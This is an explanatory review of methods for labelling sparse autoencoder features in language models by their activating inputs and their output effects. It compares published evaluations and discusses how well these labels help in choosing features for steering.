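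The input description passes if at least 80% of the texts it predicts will activate the feature do so, and at least 80% of similar texts outside its scope don't activate it. The output description needs a score of 0.5. A judge rates the functional description from 1 to 5, and it needs a 4. When a description fails, the agent revises that part, collects new evidence if necessary and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It records the repairs that worked and uses them on later features.

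Liu and colleagues report much higher output scores for DAFI than for TokenChange, but the score measures how well a label fits evidence from activating texts, which is the kind of evidence DAFI collects. DAFI used about 758,000 language model tokens per feature, compared with about 4,800 for TokenChange.

The functional description is the least certain of the three. The agent isn't allowed to propose intermediate steps it hasn't observed, so the description connects the inputs that activate the feature to its effect on the output without explaining how the model gets from one to the other. A judge decides whether the connection is coherent, and language models are good at making two topics sound related. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same evidence and rules, agreed with 80.4% of the original pass decisions on functional descriptions. In the truck example, the experiment shows that strengthening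 a feature active on trucks raises the score of "freight", but not that the model uses the feature to reason about transport.

### Labels from the components that use a feature

VocabProj, TokenChange and DAFI all look for a feature's effect in the output tokens. A feature's main effect may instead be on other parts of the network, and several recent methods examine those parts directly.

Liu and Deng look at the attention heads in the next layer. Attention heads move information between the tokens of a text. For each token a head computes a *query* vector, which represents what the token is looking for, and a *key* vector, which determines how well it matches the queries of other tokens. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder vector by the head's query and key matrices to get $q_i$ and $k_i$, the feature's contributions to each. The score for feature $i$ looking for feature $j$ is

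$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. Softmax turns these scores into shares of attention. Some features direct more than 95% of their share to just ten others, and Liu and Deng call them query specialists. Features that receive a lot of attention from several others are key hubs.

They tested both groups by setting features to zero while the model ran. Removing a query specialist changed the attention in the relevant head by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the median ratio ranged from 9 to 37. A list of promoted tokens would not reveal these large effects. In Gemma-2, features without a clear token cluster also tended to have higher attention scores than those with one. VocabProj therefore works worst on the features that most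 affect attention, at least in that model.

This method covers only one layer after the feature. It also describes the feature by listing other features, as in "makes this token look for features 812 and 4,001", so a person can't understand the description until those features have labels too.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, connect features across more than one layer. They use *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a feed-forward layer does to its input. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i'$ to a later feature $i$ on token $t$ is

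$$a_{i'}[t] \; (d_{i'} \cdot e_i)$$

where $a_{i'}[t]$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_{i'}$ is its decoder vector and $e_i$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The term in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once for every pair. An attribution graph is a map of such contributions for one particular text.

Their method WeightLens uses these fixed connections to label a feature without an explainer. It lists the tokens whose input vectors match the feature's encoder vector unusually well, finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to it, and adds their tokens to the list. It then runs the model on each token and keeps those that activate the feature. Tokens from VocabProj are optional because WeightLens can't check them. Only 32.7% of the Gemma-2-2B features received a validated label. The rest depend on context, which a list of single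 tokens can't capture.

The strength of a connection in the weights can also be misleading. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite a finding by Ameisen and colleagues that many connections between transcoder features are interference, a side effect of storing many features in a limited space. Two features may be strongly connected but never active in the same text. Averaging the contributions over a dataset reduces this problem but makes the result depend on the dataset, which is also a weakness of MaxAct.

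For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens. It samples 100 texts from across the feature's whole range of activations and removes the words that didn't help to activate it. The model then continues each text for 15 tokens, and CircuitLens calculates how much the feature contributed to the score of each new token:

$$a_i[t] \; (d_i \cdot J \cdot u_y)$$

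Here $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix for the new token $y$, and $J$ is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the feature's layer affects the residual stream at the end of the network. The explainer receives the remaining input words and the output words that the feature influenced.

One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "on" and certain verbs. CircuitLens found that its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label based on its inputs would describe it as a feature for prepositions and verbs. A list of single promoted tokens might include "basis" but would omit the rest of the phrase.

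When CircuitLens computes $J$, it holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that text. This makes the calculation manageable but leaves out any effect that works by changing attention, so CircuitLens would miss most of what a query specialist does. TokenChange recomputes everything after the clamp, so it includes these effects but can't separate them from the others.

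Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a related tool, the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes it as measuring an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. Unlike VocabProj, it accounts for the later layers, but averaging could still hide an effect that occurs in only a few contexts, such as the promotion of "fierce" in texts about animals.

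## Which labels predict a feature's triggers, and which its effects?

A feature label implies predictions that a researcher can check. For an input label, these are about which texts will activate the feature, and for an output label, about what the model will write when someone turns the feature up. The first large set of automatic labels did badly on both kinds of check.

### Early labels

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated them. OpenAI scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions from the top-scoring 0.6% on new sentences. On average, only 64% of the sentences that fitted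 a description activated its neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted its description.

GPT-4's scores didn't show which of these descriptions would do better. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but five random passages will almost never include "2001", so the label can still get a perfect score.

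They also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's value with the value it takes when the sentence mentions a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. The neurons may still affect the output. Many neurons may share one concept, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or a neuron may have an effect that a label based on its inputs wouldn't mention.

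Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but those places have no simple theme. They argue that a full account of a feature's triggers has to approximate everything the model computes before that point, while the feature's effect may be a simple pattern.

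To score a description of an effect, they let the model write with and without the intervention and ask how much more probable the description becomes to a second language model that reads the text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description, $i$ is text written with the feature turned up and $g$ is normal text. If the description is always four times as probable after the steered text as after the normal text, $S$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A very strong intervention can score well just by making the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions with the same KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

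### Two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same idea to set their clamps, and tested every label on both inputs and outputs.

In the input test, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers run all ten through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the others.

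This test is lenient because, if the unrelated sentences leave the feature at zero, the label passes when just one of the other five activates it. If none of the ten sentences activates the feature, the label fails, so a useless label for a rarely active SAE feature would pass much less than half the time. Neurons usually have some activation on any text, so a useless neuron label might pass about half the time, and the pass rates for neurons and SAE features therefore aren't directly comparable.

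In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four different values, giving 12 short texts. The researchers do the same with two random features, and a judge, GPT-4o mini, picks which of the three sets the label describes. Guessing would be right a third of the time. All three sets come from steered models, so a label can't pass just because steering makes the writing strange.

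The tests covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. These features came from both the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. The tests also covered 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

### Results

The tables show the percentage of labels that passed, averaged over layers, with 95% confidence intervals. MaxAct++, a more elaborate input method from the research lab Transluce, writes several descriptions of a neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. The last two rows of each table show results for the combined labels, which are either one description written from all the evidence or the three descriptions side by side.

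| Input test | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 feed-forward | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 50.4 ± 2.2 | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 85.6 ± 1.4 |
| MaxAct++ | not tested | not tested | not tested | 89.8 ± 1.2 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 18.2 ± 2.2 | 71.2 ± 1.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 ± 2.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 1.7 |
| All three, one label | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 86.2 ± 1.3 |
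| All three, side by side | 57.7 ± 2.2 | 31.6 ± 2.1 | 28.5 ± 2.6 | 84.9 ± 1.4 |

| Output test (chance = 33.3) | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 feed-forward | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 36.9 ± 1.9 |
| MaxAct++ | not tested | not tested | not tested | 39.0 ± 1.9 |
| VocabProj | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 45.8 ± 1.9 |
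| TokenChange | 54.9 ± 2.2 | 40.3 ± 2.2 | 72.0 ± 2.6 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |
| All three, one label | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 41.8 ± 1.9 |
| All three, side by side | 66.9 ± 2.1 | 49.9 ± 2.2 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 44.6 ± 1.9 |

On the input test, MaxAct beats both output methods in every column. It also beats them on the three other sets of features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report, which are the feed-forward SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B and both kinds from GPT-2 small. The gaps are often large. On GPT-2 small's feed-forward features, MaxAct passes 39.7% of the time and VocabProj passes 6.3%.

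The output results are mixed, although the paper says that the output methods win across all models and feature types. TokenChange scores higher than MaxAct in six of the seven sets, but the confidence intervals don't overlap in only three of them. VocabProj scores higher than MaxAct in four, with non-overlapping intervals in two, and is clearly worse on Llama's residual features. For those features, the judge picked the right set 72% of the time using labels written only from activating texts.

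Combining the methods usually helps. For Gemma-2, the best combinations beat the best single method by about 5 to 10 points on each test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues name one exception, MaxAct++, which has the best input score on Llama's neurons, probably because its selection step favors exactly what the input test measures. On inputs, merging the descriptions into one label always does at least as well as MaxAct, while listing three descriptions side by side often does much worse, even though MaxAct's is one of them. On outputs, the side-by-side format usually does better.

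Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the merged label does better on inputs partly because it is longer, which gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. If so, some of the gain comes from a lenient test rather than a better description of the feature.

They also suggest that VocabProj and TokenChange together can often replace MaxAct, even for predicting inputs, and need much less computation. Their example is Gemma's residual features, where a label from both output methods scores only 3.5 points below MaxAct. In the other six feature sets the gap is 9 to 34 points, so a researcher who needs to know when a feature activates should still collect activating texts.

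Output scores are low for features from feed-forward layers. On Gemma's feed-forward features, MaxAct scores 35.1%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the best combination reaches 49.9%, compared with 66.9% for residual features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this may be because each feed-forward layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer. Even a correct label will fail if steering the feature doesn't produce text with a recognisable theme, so the output score depends on how easy the feature is to steer as well as on the quality of its label. VocabProj also improves with layer depth.

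### Does the output test favour output labels?

Each test resembles the labelling method that scores best on it. The output test clamps the feature, as TokenChange does, and checks which texts contain the label's words or themes. The input test's instructions call for sentences that include the label's words, which suits labels written from activating texts.

The labels could still have failed the test, because it uses text that the labelling methods never saw. VocabProj did lose to MaxAct on Llama's residual features. The resemblance isn't a problem for someone who wants to steer a model, because the test measures what they need. The test is weaker evidence about what a feature does in normal use, because a prompt like "I think" usually doesn't activate the feature.

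The clamps are another concern. One feature in the paper has a label about urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions. With positive clamps the model wrote about epidemics, migration crises and, in one text, worms invading a barn. With negative clamps it wrote about films and software. In a case like this, the judge's correct answer depends on half of the texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test on 800 Gemma features with stronger clamps and got similar results, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the exact clamp strength.

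The judge could also be wrong, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test "fairly noisy". On 100 features, the judge did better at the same task than three graduate students. Six students then rated labels directly for 100 Gemma features. MaxAct was again better on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the merged label on both, but VocabProj's output ratings were slightly lower than the researchers expected from the automatic test. They suggest that people find it hard to notice small changes across many texts. The automatic judge may also give more credit than people do when a text repeats a word from the label.

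### Features that never activated

Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on the texts that MaxAct searches. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2-2B and used the output methods to look for prompts that would activate them. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the output labels and built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange listed. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

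They report reviving 85 features from feed-forward layers (9.1%) and 491 from the residual stream (62%). These percentages imply about 934 feed-forward features and 792 residual ones, which is about 124 fewer in total than the stated sample. Either some features dropped out of the analysis or one of the numbers is wrong. With either total, they revived about a third of the features.

One revived feature, in layer 23, had a VocabProj label about gaming and players. A sentence about choices and consequences for players activated it, and amplifying the feature made the model write about games.

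Of the 576 revived features, 423 activated when one listed token followed the marker that opens a text. Sentences written by the language model revived only 70. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how many features 1,600 random prompts would have revived, so we can't tell how much the output labels contributed. A single token at the start of a text is also an unusual input for a language model, and a feature that activates there may do nothing in ordinary writing.

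The result does show that whether a feature counts as "dead" depends on the texts used to test it. Paulo and colleagues have clearer evidence for this from an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. When they ran ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a web-text collection, through the model in pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the figure was 5%. With 256-token pieces from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1%.

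The choice of texts can also mislead researchers about features that do activate. Neuronpedia's 45 activating passages for a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B mostly contain the word "the", so MaxAct would probably have called it a feature for "the". Liu and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary and found 22 that activated the feature, including "InThe" and the Italian "nella" and "nel". None of the 22 appeared in those passages. A label for Italian words meaning "in the" then passed their input test perfectly.

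### Labels revised against the score

Liu and colleagues use a stricter input test for DAFI, their labelling agent. They score each label by the harmonic mean of two success rates, one for texts that should activate the feature and one for closely related texts that shouldn't. The harmonic mean is low unless both rates are high, so a label that is too broad scores badly.

DAFI was compared with two other methods on 100 features from Gemma-2-2B. For inputs, the other method was *SAGE* (2025), an agent that proposes several explanations of what activates a feature, tests them on the model and revises them. DAFI scored 91.4 and SAGE 78.3. Most of the gap comes from the related texts, where DAFI got 91.2% right and SAGE 72.8%. On texts that should activate the feature, DAFI got 91.6% right and SAGE 84.6%.

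For outputs, they compared DAFI with TokenChange. The table gives the output score as a percentage, with 20 features per layer.

| Layer | TokenChange | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 27.0 | 65.1 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 61.7 |
| 18 | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| 24 | 46.1 | 73.3 |
| All | 27.8 | 66.7 |

TokenChange does worst in the early layers, as VocabProj did in the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. DAFI does about equally well in all layers, but the comparison favours it. The score measures how well a label fits the same list of changed tokens that DAFI used to write it, and DAFI can revise a label that scores badly, while TokenChange writes each label only once. In the wider pool of 250 features from which the 100 came, DAFI's first output labels averaged 32.5, close to TokenChange's 27.8, and its final ones averaged 69.5. Most of its lead therefore comes from revising labels against the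 score. Those revisions may well improve the labels, but measuring by how much would require a test on new steered text, like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues use.

The input comparison is fairer because a language model writes test sentences from the label, and the feature either activates on them or doesn't. SAGE also revises its explanations, but DAFI optimizes directly for the score that Liu and colleagues report.

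Another possible problem is that DAFI built its store of successful repairs from 200 of the 250 features in the pool. Liu and colleagues checked this by testing DAFI on the other 50. Of these, 58% passed every part of the evaluation without the stored repairs, and 92% passed with repairs learned from 120 other features. This suggests that DAFI learned something general about labelling features, although it could still revise its labels for the held-out features against their scores.

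Because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged its own labels, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rejudge the final labels for all 250 features. The two models agreed on whether the output label passed in 87.1% of cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same lists of tokens, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels would predict new text. Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 features without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic pass decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases, but these figures are for the functional descriptions, not the output labels.

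All these tests used small open models, with at most about nine billion parameters, and the results varied a lot between them. MaxAct's labels passed the output test for 49.2% of residual features in Gemma-2-2B and 71.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues also tried DAFI, with the repairs it had learned on Gemma, on Qwen3-1.7B. Its input score there was 80.5 and its output score 49.0, both well below its scores on Gemma. Anyone using these labels on another model would have to test them there.

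## When do a feature's input label and output label disagree?

A feature's input and output labels can differ even when both are correct, as "cat" and "cute" do. Two research groups sorted features by how their two labels relate, and both found that the labels express different concepts for more than half of the features.

### Two counts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 features from Gemma Scope, Google's published set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Half came from the residual stream and half from feed-forward layers. They left out TokenChange because its labels were often similar to VocabProj's. Liu and colleagues started with 250 residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B and compared DAFI's input and output labels for the 215 whose labels passed both the input and output tests.

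| Count | Relation | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh | Similar | The promoted tokens closely match the activating ones | 41% |
| Gur-Arieh | Composition | The labels cover different aspects and give a fuller description together | 23% |
| Gur-Arieh | Abstraction | The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts | 23% |
| Gur-Arieh | Different | The labels have no clear relation | 13% |
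| Liu | Equivalent | Both labels express the same core concept | 29.3% |
| Liu | Shift | The concepts differ, but evidence supports a link | 63.7% |
| Liu | Break | Evidence supports both labels but no link between them | 7.0% |

The labels therefore differed for 59% of the features in one count and 70.7% in the other.

Liu and colleagues classify a layer 24 feature for construction materials as Equivalent. It activates on text about these materials, and turning it up promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks". A researcher who had read only the activating texts would have predicted this effect.

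The tourism feature in layer 12, which promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia, is a Shift. The label "tourism" gives the right area, but a model steered with this feature would probably name holiday destinations instead of discussing tourism. In other Shifts, the input and output concepts are further apart. One feature in layer 24 activates on text about eligibility for programs and promotes "apply" and "file". Another, in layer 0, activates on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

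Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war when turned up. Either label alone would mislead, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

One Break is a layer 0 feature that activates on "progress" and related forms but promotes British usage, such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Liu and colleagues found good evidence for both labels but no connection between them.

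### Why the two percentages aren't comparable

When selecting features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed both their input test and their output test, whereas Liu and colleagues required input labels to pass only an input test and output labels only an output test. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues' rule means that each VocabProj label had to predict the feature's triggers as well as its effects, it favoured features whose two labels are alike.

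The two counts also used different evidence for the output labels: one used VocabProj's token lists, and the other used DAFI's interventions on activating texts. DAFI mostly finds words that could follow the activating word, and these will often express a different concept from the activating word itself.

The two papers' categories don't match either. One feature that Liu and colleagues class as a Shift activates on Mswati III, the monarch of Swaziland, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Gur-Arieh and colleagues would presumably call this Abstraction. The tourism feature instead activates on a general topic and promotes particular places, and their scheme has no category for that.

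Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted their features by hand, while Liu and colleagues used a language model and then reviewed its answers. Two researchers who independently assigned relations to 40 of the features agreed on 70% of them, so the boundaries between the categories are fairly loose.

DAFI's procedure probably also led to more Shifts and fewer Breaks. The agent can keep revising its work until a judge accepts a connection between the two ends, and the language model that sorted the features was then given the agent's description of the connection and the judge's score for it. The Break category contains 15 features (7.0%). Of the 215 features that passed at both ends, 200 also passed the test of the connection and 15 failed it. These may well be the same 15 features, in which case Break means little more than a low score from the judge.

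Even with identical methods, a sample of 100 features has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The counts are good evidence that the two labels often differ, but not of how often they differ in language models generally.

### Predicting the next word

Training adjusts a language model to predict the next token, which is rarely the same as the current one. At some point, the model must therefore turn a representation of the text so far into a representation of what is likely to follow. A feature involved in this step would have different input and output labels even if both were perfectly accurate.

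Some of the best examples come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which steered Gemma-2-2B with features that activate on the same words that VocabProj lists for them. One such feature, in layer 18, has forms of "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model keep writing "lenses". A feature for "entered" made the model write "into", one for "long" made it write "term", and one for "mission" made it write "statement".

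To find out how general this is, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the generated words and the word at the top of each feature's list:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they occur together more often. Features that activate on the words in their own list produced words with a much higher PMI than other features. The sample is small, since only 100 to 200 pairs per model had a PMI value.

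A feature's input and output labels may match even when what activates the feature differs from what it does. This is a problem for the 41% of features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call Similar. An explainer given a list that is mostly forms of "contact" would probably write a label about contact, and the MaxAct label would match. Neither label would show that the feature makes the model write about lenses.

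### Depth in the network

Arad and colleagues also measured how the two ends change from layer to layer. Their *input score* is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens, $T$, that appear among its top 20 VocabProj tokens, $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score* they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest and compare it with the highest-ranked one before the change:

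$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the term in brackets stays close to 1 for any token with a reasonable chance of being chosen. The output score is therefore almost equal to the probability of the most likely token on the list.

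They computed both scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It activates on "primary", and its VocabProj list contains forms of the same word. Weak steering had no visible effect, and very strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count this as no effect, though it looks related to "primary school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its VocabProj list contains forms of "hair", and steering with it produced a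 fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The pattern supports the idea that early features mostly respond to particular words and late ones mostly promote them, but both scores depend on the VocabProj list. A low input score in a late layer means only that the feature's triggers differ from the words it promotes, and those triggers may still be clear. A high input score in an early layer may come partly from the matrix that Gemma shares between input and output. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma models and name this as a limitation.

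### Suppression and wrong labels

Some features may mainly lower the scores of certain words, and neither count would show this clearly. VocabProj labels mix promoted and suppressed tokens, and DAFI's score favours labels that cover only the promoted ones. If a feature mainly suppresses tokens, its DAFI label would therefore describe the smaller increases, and we would learn little about the feature by comparing that label with the input label. Neither group reports how many of its features are like this.

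One or both labels may also be wrong. In the count by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, passing the output test is weak evidence that a label is correct. VocabProj labels for Gemma's feed-forward features passed 37.2% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. If the judge either recognises the steered text or guesses, it recognised the text for only about 6% of these features, and about five in six of the passes were luck. For residual features, where 56.5% passed, luck would account for nearly two in five passes. A label that passed by luck can still be correct, but its pass is little evidence of that.

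One of the paper's examples in the Different category may be a labelling error. For a feature in layer 19, the MaxAct label was "notable locations, organizations, or events", while the VocabProj label was about self-reflection, purpose and generalization. The TokenChange label for the same feature centres on the term "general". The promoted tokens may have been mostly forms of that word, and the philosophical theme an error by the explainer. If so, the link to organisations could be names such as "General Assembly", and the feature would belong under Composition.

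### Artefacts of the method

The method can also create or hide a difference. In early layers, VocabProj often repeats a feature's triggers, which can make two different labels look alike. Liu and colleagues consider the middle layers the hardest case, because neither the activating texts nor VocabProj reliably indicates what steering will do there.

Clamping a feature to a large value can make its output label differ from its input label. When Liu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at three or more times a feature's usual strength, the model mostly repeated tokens. For the layer 8 feature, "school" also appeared only at high strength. An output label based on "school" would describe the steered model but might be unrelated to what the feature does in ordinary text.

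### How to tell a real mapping from an artefact

To check whether the feature for business competition really promotes "war", a researcher could remove the feature while the model processes texts where it is naturally active, and see whether "war" becomes less likely. The texts should not have been used to write either label.

An SAE doesn't rebuild the model's activations perfectly, so replacing the activations with the SAE's version would add errors that have nothing to do with the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by adding back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. In the notation used for SAEs above, setting feature $i$ to the value $\alpha$ then amounts to

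$$x' = x + (\alpha - h_i)\,d_i$$

so with $\alpha = 0$ the only change is that the feature's own contribution disappears. The researcher would measure the drop in the score of "war" and compare it with the drop after removing other features that are equally active in the same texts. They would also measure some words from another feature's output label, to check that the change is specific to "war".

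If the mapping is part of the model's ordinary behaviour, raising the feature within its normal range should have the opposite effect, and both effects on the score should appear in business texts. If the score for "war" rises only when the feature is set to many times its normal value, the clamp is the more likely explanation. If the scores of the words on the VocabProj list don't change at all, the list is probably an artefact of applying the output matrix to a vector from an early layer.

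For "progress" and British usage, the researcher could also check whether the feature is more active in British texts, and whether removing it there makes "whilst" less likely. A positive result would change the classification from Break to Shift. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information and compensate for the removed one.

Liu and Deng's removals don't account for the direction of the change, and DAFI's interventions lead to labels for what happens when a feature is turned up, so neither amounts to this full test.

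### Choosing features for steering

The difference between the labels has practical consequences when someone picks a feature to steer with. In AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, researchers try to make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

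$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the others scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. AxBench used SAE features whose existing labels matched the concept. SAEs scored much worse than prompting the model to include the concept.

Arad and colleagues suspected that the features were the problem. They ran the benchmark on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with a low output score. LoRA, in the table, trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

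| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. They describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered result with the figures AxBench reported. The rest of that gain came from using different instructions and a different judge. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, while LoRA and prompting were evaluated on all of them.

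A separate experiment on both Gemma models measured how often steered text contained words from the feature's VocabProj list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5 or 0.6 words per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The output score uses the same list of words, so some of this gain follows from how the features were selected.

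Liu and colleagues tried the output-score filter on Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. They used 500 pairs of a concept and a layer-20 feature, which scored 0.140 on average without a filter. They also tried a filter in which a language model reads DAFI's labels and scores and judges whether a feature is suitable for steering. Because each filter can keep more or fewer of the pairs, they plotted the average score at every level of strictness and compared the areas under the curves. DAFI's filter came out 23.2% above no filter and 30.5% above the output-score filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

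DAFI's advantage is small in absolute terms. A 23.2% increase on 0.140 gives about 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so most of the features still steered badly. The output score also takes one run of the model per feature, whereas DAFI uses hundreds of thousands of language model tokens. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the result on the larger model. They didn't repeat the 9B experiment, and the two studies differ in model size, judge, instructions and the rule for choosing steering strength.

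In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues found that SAEs with better input labels were only somewhat better at steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models and scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these scores and AxBench-style steering scores was 0.298. Roughly speaking, if you pick two of these SAEs at random, the one with the better input labels also steers better about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. This correlation is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well an individual feature's label predicts its effect.

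They also propose a way to select features that ignores labels altogether. Take the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

which is low when the model spreads little probability outside a few tokens that it considers about equally likely. Then turn a feature up, compute $C_k$ again, and keep the features for which it changes most in either direction. They report that this improved steering scores by 52.5% on average over selection by output score. Among the features selected this way, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. A feature can therefore have a strong effect on the output and still not have a good input label.

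*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives indirect evidence of the same problem for sets of features. It tests several methods that rank features by activation statistics and steer with the top $k$ at once. None of the methods improved steadily as $k$ grew, which suggests that some highly ranked features do nothing useful or counteract the others.

The best evidence for input labels comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicts the tag, and they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low output-score threshold. On Gemma-2-9B, features chosen this way steered nearly as well as the LoRA result that AxBench reported, although prompting was still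 better. Performance fell only modestly when they removed the output score.

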